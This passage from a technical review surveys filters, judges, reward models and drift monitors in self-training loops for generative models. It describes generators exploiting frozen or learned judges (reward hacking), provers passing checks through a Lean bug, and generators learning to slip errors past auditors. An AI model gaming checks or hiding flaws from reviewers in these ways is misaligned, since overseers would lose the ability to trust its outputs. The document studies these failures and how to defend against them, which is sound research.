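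The frozen judge also became stale. The researchers compared its scores with those of an outside panel of three models trained to predict human preferences. On the generator's current images, the rank correlation between judge and panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Part of this drop may be a statistical effect, because scores correlate less when optimisation has pushed them into a narrow range. But if the scores are normally distributed, the spread of the judge's scores would have to shrink to about 16% of its original size for that effect to explain the whole drop.

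Sharing weights made the judge less accurate. Before training, the researchers prepared 300 prompts, each with one good and one bad image. The original judge gave the good image the higher score 81.2% of the time (an AUC of 0.812). After training with shared weights, it did so 63.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the bad image only narrowly missed the prompt, the figure was 58.5%.

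The frozen judge still scored 81.2% on this test at the end, even though its agreement with the panel on current images had collapsed, so anyone monitoring the filter with a fixed test set would have missed the problem.

To test refreshing the judge, the researchers trained the generator for five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they updated the judge on current images that it had labelled itself, then froze it again. Its agreement with the panel recovered after each refresh, but by less each time. The correlation peaked at 0.50 after the first refresh and at only 0.19 after the fourth. Each recovery also faded before the round ended. The researchers did not run the same procedure with outside labels, so the experiment doesn't directly show how much of the failure the self-assigned labels caused.

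### Scoring one image in sixteen from outside

*Self-Verifier Capture* proposes separate remedies for the changing judge and its blind spots. The judge changes with the generator for the first 250 steps and is then frozen. This removed 89% of the extra gap that shared weights had caused between self-assigned and outside scores. But the panel's scores still fell about as much as they did with a judge frozen from the start.

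In 35 runs with penalties of different strengths for moving away from the original model, none kept the panel's scores from falling while allowing as much learning as the repair did. The likelihood measurements suggest that the overrated images are close to ones the original model might have produced, which would explain this result.

The researchers therefore replaced the judge's score with the panel's for about one image in sixteen. They chose these images by comparing the frozen judge with the generator's current weights, which can still act as a second judge. On the quarter of steps where the two judges' scores had moved furthest apart, the panel scored the three images out of 12 that the current weights overrated most. The researchers then fitted a line to the panel's corrections and used it to adjust the scores of the other nine. The full method also has the frozen judge grade noisy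 versions of each image, which makes it harder to earn a high score with a superficial trick.

| Source of reward | Images scored from outside | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 49.5 | 76.9 |
| Frozen judge alone | None | 44.9 | 74.5 |
| Frozen judge and panel, basic version | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 78.3 |
| Frozen judge and panel, basic version | 1 in 4 | 53.1 | 78.0 |
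| Panel alone | All | 51.5 | 77.8 |
| Separate vision-language model | All | 56.0 | 79.0 |
| Full repair | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 81.3 |

GenEval, like DPG-Bench, tests how well images match their prompts. The full repair scored 15.3 points higher on GenEval than training with the frozen judge alone, and the basic version, which has no noisy views or targeted selection, accounts for 9.5 of those points. The basic version should also be the easiest part to adapt to text. On a second image generator, Show-o2, the full repair raised GenEval from 73.0 to 79.2, while training with the frozen judge alone lowered it to 69.4.

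More outside scoring made the basic version worse. When the panel scored every image, its average score rose about four times as much as under the full repair, but GenEval improved far less. The panel's members are learned models too, and the generator was probably exploiting their blind spots or improving qualities, such as visual appeal, that GenEval doesn't measure. The panel shares no parameters with the generator, but its scores can still be wrong.

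One image in sixteen is only about 1,300 images per run. People could label that many, although nobody has tested the method with human labels during training.

### Fresh labels for a reward model

For language models, developers usually refresh the reward model through iterated RLHF. They collect new preferences on the latest generator's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise the generator again. Unlike Ackermann and colleagues' reweighting of old comparisons, this provides labels for kinds of answer that no earlier generator wrote.

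In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter generator. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger "gold" reward model in place of people. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and they trained a much smaller reward model on the labels.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the generator's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at such distances. The reward model's scores came closer to the gold scores with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

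Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, at least partly because it used up to four times as much data. But a reward model trained on only the newest comparisons also did much better than the first one, which had the same amount of data, so labelling the current generator's answers seems to help even without more data. Averaging the reward models from different rounds helped little further at this size, although combining somewhat larger ones worked better.

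These gains depended on restarting the generator from its original version every round, so that only the preference data or reward models carried over. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's generator, as most self-training loops do. That generator overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. With restarts and the same way of combining data, performance improved every round. Continuing likely did worse because a better reward model can't easily undo what a generator has already learned from a worse one, especially once the generator's outputs have lost variety.

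The gold model's labels are correct by definition in this experiment. If people or another model supplied the labels, fresh ones would still keep the reward model up to date, but it would learn any mistakes the labellers consistently made.

### Training the verifier and generator together

Developers can train one model continuously as both generator and verifier, instead of refreshing the filter between rounds. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, did this for maths without outside labels. Their method, TTRL-CoCoV, treats each problem differently depending on how many of the model's attempts agree.

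| Share giving the most common answer | Answer used as the label | What trains on it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | The most common answer | Generator and verifier |
| 40% to 60% | The most common answer | Generator only |
| Below 40% | The most common answer that passes the verifier, if any | Generator and verifier |

To check an answer, the model substitutes it back into the problem and looks for a contradiction. It does this eight times and accepts the answer if more than half of the checks pass. Training penalizes the verifier more for wrongly accepting an answer than for wrongly rejecting one.

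They trained Qwen3-4B on about 14,000 problems from DAPO, the set on which the self-rewarded model of Shafayat and colleagues collapsed. Qwen3-4B's average over six benchmarks rose from 31.3% to 42.5%, compared with 32.7% for plain majority voting and 45.6% for training with true answers. When Li, Shan and colleagues stopped updating the verifier, its error rate rose above 35%, and the generator did worse on all five benchmarks they tested. On AIME 2025, the generator solved 9.8% of problems instead of 18.2%.

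This is good evidence that a frozen verifier can limit a generator's improvement, and it shows that self-assigned labels are sometimes good enough to retrain the verifier. The labels in TTRL-CoCoV come largely from problems on which the model agrees with itself, where majority answers are usually right. Substituting an answer back into the problem can also reveal mistakes that the model would repeat if it solved the problem again. The image judge had neither advantage because it only graded the current outputs and trained on its own grades.

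The method can still label a wrong answer as correct if the model gives it often. Once 40% of attempts agree, the verifier no longer affects the label, so it can block a wrong answer only below that level. Above 60% agreement, the wrong answer would also train the verifier to accept it. Even with the heavier penalty for wrong acceptances, the verifier's false-positive ratio was about 0.6. If that is the share of wrong answers it accepts, the verifier is still a weak filter.

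In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) train one model both to write programs and to compare them in pairs, scoring each program from 1 to 10. Running the programs on tests shows which are correct, and the results determine the reward for both tasks. The verifier therefore always trains on the generator's current programs, with labels that don't depend on its own scores.

Even with reliable labels, the verifier learned to give every program a middling score unless the researchers took further precautions. The generator could also collapse into writing empty programs, because a verifier that shares the generator's parameters earns an easy reward for recognising them as wrong. The researchers solved the first problem by rewarding only scores close to the correct extreme, and the second by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

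*V1* also trained a version whose verifier learned from programs the original model had written before training began. The labels were of the same kind, but the programs no longer matched what the generator was writing. When each model chose among its own programs, the version trained on current programs was more accurate on all three coding benchmarks. This tests the effect of outdated examples more directly than a comparison with a frozen verifier, which would receive no training at all. But the verifier in *V1* never decides what the generator learns from, so the result doesn't show how a verifier's mistakes would affect a self-training loop.

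According to *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), the developers of DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical reasoning system from November 2025, used human ratings of a verifier's feedback to train a second model, the meta-verifier. The meta-verifier's grades then helped train the verifier. This extends the use of a limited number of human ratings to much more data. However, the meta-verifier is also a learned filter, so it could become outdated when the verifier's feedback changes.

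Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar approach with GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier, and it barely improved the verifier's ability to guide a fixed generator. This is weak evidence about DeepSeekMath-V2 itself, because its meta-verifier was trained on human ratings.

### Why a frozen verifier could still help

Wu and Raghunathan froze the verifier while training the generator, and the generator still improved substantially. They had first taught the verifier to find mistakes, using a copy of the same model as its teacher. The teacher could see a reference solution, which makes flaws much easier to find, and the verifier learned to give the same feedback without seeing the solution.

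The generator, based on Qwen3-8B, had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning with known answers. In the next stage, it wrote a solution, received the frozen verifier's comments and tried again, for several rounds. Accuracy on first attempts rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Using the same extra computation for ordinary training brought no gain.

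The reward depended only on whether the final answer matched the known one, not on the frozen verifier's judgment. If the verifier wrongly accepted a solution, the attempt ended and earned no reward, while if it wrongly rejected one, the generator had to try again and might still finish with the right answer. The false-accept rate in the selection arithmetic was therefore zero for final answers, however poor the verifier's comments were. In TTRL-CoCoV, by contrast, the verifier helps choose the labels, so its mistakes can become training targets.

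Another experiment supports this explanation. When the generator commented on its own work instead of relying on a specially trained verifier, first-attempt accuracy over both groups of problems was 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier and 23.7% before this stage. Most of the gain on first attempts therefore came from practising revision with a reliable reward. The trained verifier mattered more after 20 rounds of feedback, when accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without. The generator went through only one such training stage, so the results don't show how long the frozen verifier's comments would stay useful.

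### Testing a new verifier against the old one

A developer who updates a filter needs some way to tell whether the new version is better. *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a rule for this as part of a method called UCoE. The method updates both the agent's memory of useful procedures and the verifier, which is a program that combines scores on several written criteria. It leaves all model weights unchanged.

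The rule relies on pairs of responses that the researchers call contrasts. Each pair consists of an ordinary response and a copy with one property deliberately spoiled, for example by leaving out required content, adding an unsupported claim or inserting irrelevant material. No verifier has to label the better response because the researchers know which copy they spoiled. They use some contrasts to choose among candidate verifiers and a held-out set to compare the winner with the current verifier. They replace the current verifier only if the winner does better.

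UCoE ranks candidates by their accuracy on the kind of flaw they handle worst. If p is that accuracy, the score is

driving capacity = ¼ × (2p − 1)

which is 0 for guessing and 0.25 for a perfect verifier. Suppose one candidate detects three kinds of flaw with 95%, 90% and 55% accuracy, and another with 75%, 74% and 73%. The first has the higher average, but its driving capacity is only 0.025, against 0.115 for the second. UCoE would choose the second, which is sensible in a loop where the generator may come to produce mainly the flaws that the filter handles worst.

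Even a clear improvement in the verifier may have little effect on the output. Xu and colleagues show that the gain also depends on how often the two responses being compared differ in quality. If only 20% of pairs contain one adequate and one inadequate response, raising the verifier's accuracy on those pairs from 75% to 85% increases the share of chosen responses that are adequate by just 2 percentage points.

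With Qwen3-8B, the evaluators preferred UCoE's responses to directly generated ones an average of 59% of the time across six open-ended benchmarks. Most of the gain came from revising the current response, and updating the verifier added less. The weights never changed, so the agent's outputs probably drifted much less than they would in a self-training loop.

The contrasts can also go out of date because they stay fixed while the agent changes, like the 300 image pairs on which the frozen judge kept scoring 81.2%. A new verifier could therefore beat the old one on every known kind of flaw and still miss a kind that appeared later. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that success on the contrasts carries over only if the contrasts resemble the errors in the agent's actual revisions.

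## Which filter designs hold up as the generator changes?

A filter is more likely to keep working over many rounds if it passes four tests, though few designs pass more than two. Its signal should not depend on the generator, or the two may share mistakes. It should check the property the developer wants rather than something that correlates with it. It should cover the whole training set as well as single outputs, because checking outputs one at a time can't reveal missing content. Finally, the developer should measure how many bad outputs it accepts from the current generator.

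### Running programs and checking proofs

Unlike a learned judge, a set of tests doesn't become outdated as the generator changes, but it covers only some inputs. A program that fails on 1% of inputs passes 100 randomly chosen tests 37% of the time, and 1,000 tests about 0.004% of the time. If the tests stay the same every round, adding more helps less, because the generator can learn to write programs that pass those tests but fail on other inputs. Keeping the tests hidden and writing new ones between rounds should reduce this risk.

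A formal proof covers every case. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel verifies each step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. But a person or a language model has to translate that statement from ordinary language, and the kernel can't check whether the translation is faithful. According to *FaithSieve* (2026), automatic translation may omit assumptions, reverse an implication or replace the claim with a different one that is provable.

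Such faults occur in widely used problem sets. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) examined 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of them backed by a machine-checkable proof of a defect. The versions overlap and some warnings are false alarms, so these counts don't give an error rate. Some faults come from Lean's conventions that subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0 and that dividing by zero also gives 0. One statement had contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion can be proved.

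False statements and overly easy ones affect a self-training loop differently. A false statement wastes effort but adds nothing to the training set, because no prover can prove it. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements, two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that an AI agent missed in several rounds of its own review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples.

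Statements that are too easy enter the training set out of proportion to their number. Suppose 5% of statements are trivial by mistake, and a model proves 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. The trivial ones supply 32% of the accepted proofs. If the model also writes the statements, its next version will probably write more of the trivial kind. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a real example of a mistakenly trivial statement. Aristotle, an AI proving system, solved a weaker version of Erdős Problem 124 than Erdős intended, and nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

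Provers can also exploit bugs in the checking software. A bug in Lean before version 4.20.0 let one command report success without a complete proof, and at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it.

People need to check a fixed set of statements only once, and language models can help them decide which to read first. On 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

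### Why adding judges may not help

Many properties, such as whether an explanation is clear, can't be checked by a test or proof, so developers often combine several learned judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which ensembles of reward models often reduced over-optimisation, especially when their members differed before fine-tuning. The ensembles did not remove errors that their members shared.

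If k judges have errors of equal variance, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging their scores reduces the error variance to a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/k of a single judge's. With a correlation of 0.5, fifteen judges leave 53% of the variance, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%, the level two independent judges would reach.

Newer results suggest that different models make many of the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote also included weaker models, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

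Requiring every judge to approve an output can make a flaw that they all miss spread faster. Suppose that each of three judges accepts 90% of good outputs, that their mistaken rejections are independent, and that all three always accept one particular flaw. With a single judge, the odds of that flaw grow by a factor of 1/0.9, or 1.11, per round, while with three, only 73% of good outputs pass and the factor is 1.37. After five rounds, the odds have grown 1.7-fold with one judge and 4.9-fold with three. The strict rule also suppresses any flaw that at least one judge reliably catches, so its value depends on how much the judges' blind spots overlap. Training can increase that overlap, as it did when Zhou used a strict ensemble as the reward.

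Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all make. It also may not be a good guide to which outputs people should label. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing outputs by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

### Staying close to real data

A filter can also compare outputs with real data. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for image generators in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*. They froze the encoder of a generator trained only on real images, then trained a small classifier to recognise each image's class from the encoder's output. In every later round, they pooled real images with everything generated so far and kept the 1,000 images that the classifier most confidently assigned to their correct class.

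Images from later generations got lower scores, so the filter kept more real and early-generation images than random selection did, and it gave a better FID over five generations. An alternative score, which rated whole batches by how well their classes separated, worked poorly when batches mixed real and generated images.

The method probably helps mostly by finding the real images in the pool. When Ferbach and colleagues selected images by a classifier's confidence without mixing in real ones, the class proportions became increasingly uneven.

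He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested a distance filter on radiology reports generated by GPT-2 models in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. Real reports made up a quarter of the training data. The filter turned each report into a vector, measured its distance to the ten nearest real reports, and kept the closest three quarters of the generated ones. The filter also favoured unusual real reports. After four generations, the models used 93 different words with the filter and 43 without it.

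The filter more than doubled the number of words that remained, but the vocabulary had started at 6,025 words, so over 98% of it still disappeared. Adding real data helped more. Perplexity on real reports was 8.1 with the filter and 8.2 without it, but 6.8 with no filter when half of the training data was real.

A distance rule can also reject the rare cases that are most important for training a medical model. If the real data contain only three reports of some condition, at least seven of the ten real reports nearest to a new report of it describe something else.

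Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, give a theoretical argument for a filter that pulls the generator towards good data. In a one-dimensional version with constant strength b, the error e changes each round as follows:

new e = (1 − b) × old e + sampling noise

Han and colleagues present this as a way to avoid collapse with a constant sample size, but their proof that the error vanishes assumes that the noise shrinks to zero, which it would not do with a constant sample size. The error would still stay bounded. With b = 0.3, its variance settles at about twice what one round of sampling adds, whereas without the pull it grows every round. In practice, their filter pulls towards an estimate based on examples labelled as good, so it can't correct mistakes in those labels.

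### Recognising machine-written text

A detector can be used to look for human texts in an unlabeled mix of human and generated ones. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained a detector on texts by people and 27 language models. It scored a random machine-written text higher than a random human one 98.6% of the time, or 94.3% when the subjects and the model were new to it. They then drew texts for training a language model with probability proportional to (1 − q)^b, where q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote the text and b adjusts for the detector's bias.

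Over nine generations, this prevented the decline that GPT-2 and SmolLM2 suffered when they trained on the whole pool. With equal amounts of human and generated text, the models did slightly better than models trained on the human text alone, so some of the generated text was useful. Both models were small, with at most 360 million parameters.

A detector of machine-generated text estimates whether a model wrote a text, not how good the text is, so it would tend to reject excellent generated answers and accept mistakes written by people. In a loop without human text, it could only select the outputs that look most human, and training on them would probably make the generator better at evading the detector.

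Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole corpus instead of single texts. They measure the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly rare word sequences die out, and how much three small language models disagree about its perplexity. If x holds these three numbers, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance in text from before generative AI, the score is

√( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

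This is a distance from normal human text in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations between the measures.

The filter's threshold has to be set carefully. Myakala and colleagues aimed to flag 5% of clean texts, but when they set the threshold using the same few texts that had defined "normal", it flagged 21% of clean texts in three of six subject areas. With a separate calibration sample, the rate was between 4% and 7% in every area.

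The rest of the evidence is limited. Myakala and colleagues found that vocabulary variety alone tracked the amount of contamination better than the combined score (a correlation of 0.97 against 0.93), but they used hand-written repetitive text and did not test text generated over repeated rounds. Removing high-scoring text also did not improve a model's recall of eight planted facts, which was already high. When they removed 75% of a corpus that was 70% contaminated, they deleted two or three of those facts.

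### The designs compared

The table applies the four tests to these designs and to others from earlier sections.

| Design | Independent of the generator? | What it checks | Covers the whole corpus? | Has anyone measured its errors on current outputs? | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perplexity | No | Predictability | No | No | No tier beat the starting model (Nakamura and colleagues) | Accepts loops and familiar errors |
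| Majority vote | No | Agreement | No | Yes | Labels went from 70% to 35% correct as problems got harder (*AERO*) | Popular wrong answers |
| Frozen judge | Partly | A learned idea of quality | No | Yes | Agreement with an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 (*Self-Verifier Capture*) | Becomes outdated |
| Frozen judge plus a few outside scores | Partly | The same, with corrections | No | Yes, on a small share | GenEval rose from 49.5 to 60.2 (*Self-Verifier Capture*) | Errors in the outside scores |
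| Judge that answers first | Partly | Correctness, if it can solve the problem | No | Yes | Accepted about 1% of wrong answers (Zhou) | Mistakes it shares with the generator |
| Reward model with fresh outside labels | Mostly | What the labels capture | No | Yes | Less over-optimisation in later rounds (Wolf and colleagues) | Labellers' consistent mistakes |
| Ensemble | Depends on its members | A learned idea of quality | No | Yes | Unanimous false accepts rose from 41% to 73% (Zhou) | Shared blind spots |
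| Program or solver | Yes | Behaviour on the tests, or the stated constraints | No | Sometimes | Puzzle accuracy rose from 52% to 79% (Liao and colleagues) | Outputs that suit the tests but not the task |
| Formal proof | Yes | The formal statement | No | Only of the statements | 398 proven defects in benchmarks (Ammanamanchi and colleagues) | Statements that are too weak |
| Closeness to real data | Mostly | Resemblance | No | No | Vocabulary of 93 words instead of 43 (He and colleagues) | Rejects rare good outputs |
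| Machine-text detector | Mostly | Who wrote the text | Only SynthSentry | Yes, for authorship | No collapse in nine generations with human text in the pool (Drayson and colleagues) | Ignores quality |
| Skill-based diversity check | Mostly | Variety of methods | Partly, through stored questions | Roughly, using GPT-4o | Gains in all five rounds (Li, He and colleagues) | Accepts varied but invalid questions |

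Most of these filters can't detect that a subject has disappeared, so a developer also needs a way to monitor the generator or the corpus as a whole.

### What drift monitors can detect

A drift monitor measures the generator after each round, usually on a fixed set of prompts, and warns when the measurement changes too much. It doesn't accept or reject outputs.

*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) tracked entropy on 2,000 fixed prompts while a small model trained repeatedly on its own stories. A fall in entropy below half its starting value typically triggered the warning. The paper defines collapse as perplexity on real text passing five times its lowest value. In the median run, the warning came in generation 4 and collapse in generation 6. The warning came before collapse in all five runs.

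Early warning matters because later generations take more real data and training to repair. After brief retraining with 0.5% real data, the generation 4 model recovered to a perplexity of 57, but the generation 8 model reached only 124. With 10% real data and four times as much training, all the versions Zhang tested recovered to between 37 and 41.

A second experiment, with GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, shows how hard it is to choose a threshold.

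| Generation | Entropy, no real data | Perplexity, no real data | Entropy, 10% real data | Perplexity, 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without real data, entropy began falling in the first generation while perplexity was still improving, as Zhang's account predicts. But entropy crossed the halfway mark of 1.74 only in generation 4, when perplexity had already doubled from its lowest point, so a threshold set there would have triggered late. With 10% real data, entropy crossed the mark in generation 2, which would have been a false alarm because perplexity never rose much and later recovered.

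Zhang also automatically reduced the share of generated text when entropy fell. On the stories, this prevented collapse and gave a final perplexity of 11.9. Holding the share constant at 27%, the automatic method's average, did slightly better at 10.9, but a developer would not have known in advance to choose 27%.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, measure the variety of a generator's answers. A frozen encoder turns each answer into a vector of 384 numbers, which become the columns of a matrix M. The measure is

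log det(MMᵀ) = Σ log λ_i

where each eigenvalue λ_i describes how much the answers extend in one direction. As answers become more alike, some eigenvalues approach zero and the sum falls steeply. Gu and colleagues correct for the number of answers and add a small constant to keep the logarithm finite.

Over 50 generations of writing and retraining, the measure fell by 151 when each generation restarted from the original model and by 1,537 when each continued training from the previous one. Spread over 384 directions, these drops mean that the typical eigenvalue shrank by about a third with restarting and by 98% without it. Restarting also limited the growth of traits in experiments by Roe and colleagues, and over-optimisation in those by Wolf and colleagues.

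Gu and colleagues also calculated a more conservative measure, which allows for the greatest possible variety in answers outside the sample. It fell by 142 with restarts but by only 2 without them, even though the loss was much larger without restarts.

Neither entropy nor the determinant shows whether answers are correct. Entropy also falls when a model becomes confident for good reason, and varied nonsense can keep the determinant high. Vocabulary size can also mislead. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on its own eye-clinic notes, its vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words, while terms for diagnosing types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. Tracking those terms directly would have revealed the loss, but this requires knowing which terms matter.

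### Auditing 300 accepted outputs

None of these measurements replaces reading some of the outputs. Suppose that people check n accepted outputs, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. If the true share of bad outputs is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If people check 300 accepted outputs and find no bad ones, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 0.99% of the accepted outputs are bad. That limit rises to 1.6% if they find one bad output and to 2.6% if they find three.

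This limit applies only to the round the sample came from. About 22% of such audits would miss a flaw present in 0.5% of accepted outputs. If the flaw's odds then grew by a factor of 1.58 per round, as in the running example, it would reach 4.8% of accepted outputs five rounds later, and a new audit would almost certainly find it. Over ten rounds, some of the ten limits may be wrong by chance. To be 95% confident that all ten hold, with the same 1% limit, a developer would need about 530 clean outputs per round.

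The sample must come from outputs the filter has just accepted from the current generator. An old test set can hide the problem completely, as it did with the frozen image judge. Sampling before the filter doesn't work, because a filter that favours a flaw makes it more common in the accepted set than it was before filtering. The sample must also be random, because checking only low-scoring outputs would miss the flaws that the filter rates highly.

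The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every bad output. If they catch only 80%, a clean audit of 300 outputs gives a limit of 1.2%, and the limit rises to 2% if they catch half. They may catch a smaller share over time, because selection can make errors more convincing. Planting known errors in the sample would help measure that share.

Expert checks can be informative. In a study by He and colleagues, two physicians corrected 100 generated discharge summaries, 25 from each of four generations. On average, they had to rewrite 57% of the content in the first generation, 65% in the second and about 88% in the last two. The study's training loop had no filter, but the same check would work on filtered outputs.

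An audit stops being reliable if its results become a training signal. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a filter, and 1.5% of the outputs each version accepts are bad. The developer keeps the first version that passes an audit of 300 accepted outputs without errors. Any one version would pass about 1% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 19%. Rewarding the generator for passing would be worse, because it could learn to write errors that the auditors miss. After a failed audit, the developer can use the labels to repair the filter, but should test the repair on a new random sample.

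### Labels, lost data and limits on training

At five minutes per output, ten audits of 300 outputs each take 250 hours. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% would require about 3,000 clean outputs per round, or 2,500 hours in total. Computation can also take a long time. On one processor core, SynthSentry's three scoring models needed roughly 3,700 to 7,000 hours per billion tokens, though Myakala and colleagues didn't optimise them or use graphics processors.

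Stricter filtering also rejects more good outputs, which an audit of accepted outputs can't detect. Suppose 1% of outputs cover a rare subject, and the filter accepts these half as often as the others even though they are all good. If each new model keeps the same mix of subjects as the accepted set, the rare subject's share falls to about 0.03% after five rounds. Developers can look for this by comparing pass rates between subjects and reading a sample of the rejected outputs.

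Another safeguard is to limit how far the generator may move, usually with a KL penalty. A firm limit on the KL divergence from the starting model also limits how common a flaw can become. If the flaw's share goes from s₀ to s, the divergence must be at least

s ln(s/s₀) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − s₀))

Even under a limit of 1 nat, a flaw that starts in 0.1% of outputs could reach 22%. A limit of 0.1 nats would hold it to 3.7%, but would also rule out most useful changes, since a single round of best-of-4 can use up to 0.64 nats.

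The limit must also be measured from the original model. If each round can instead move 0.1 nats from the previous version, the same flaw could reach 3.7% after one round, 15% after two and 33% after three. These are worst cases, but a filter that strongly favours a flaw pushes the model toward them. In *Self-Verifier Capture*, penalties could not prevent the decline without also holding back learning.

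Stopping early works better when developers choose the stopping point using an outside measurement, such as the small set of true answers that Shafayat and colleagues used. By the time an audit reveals a decline, the best version may be several rounds old, so developers need to save the model from every round.
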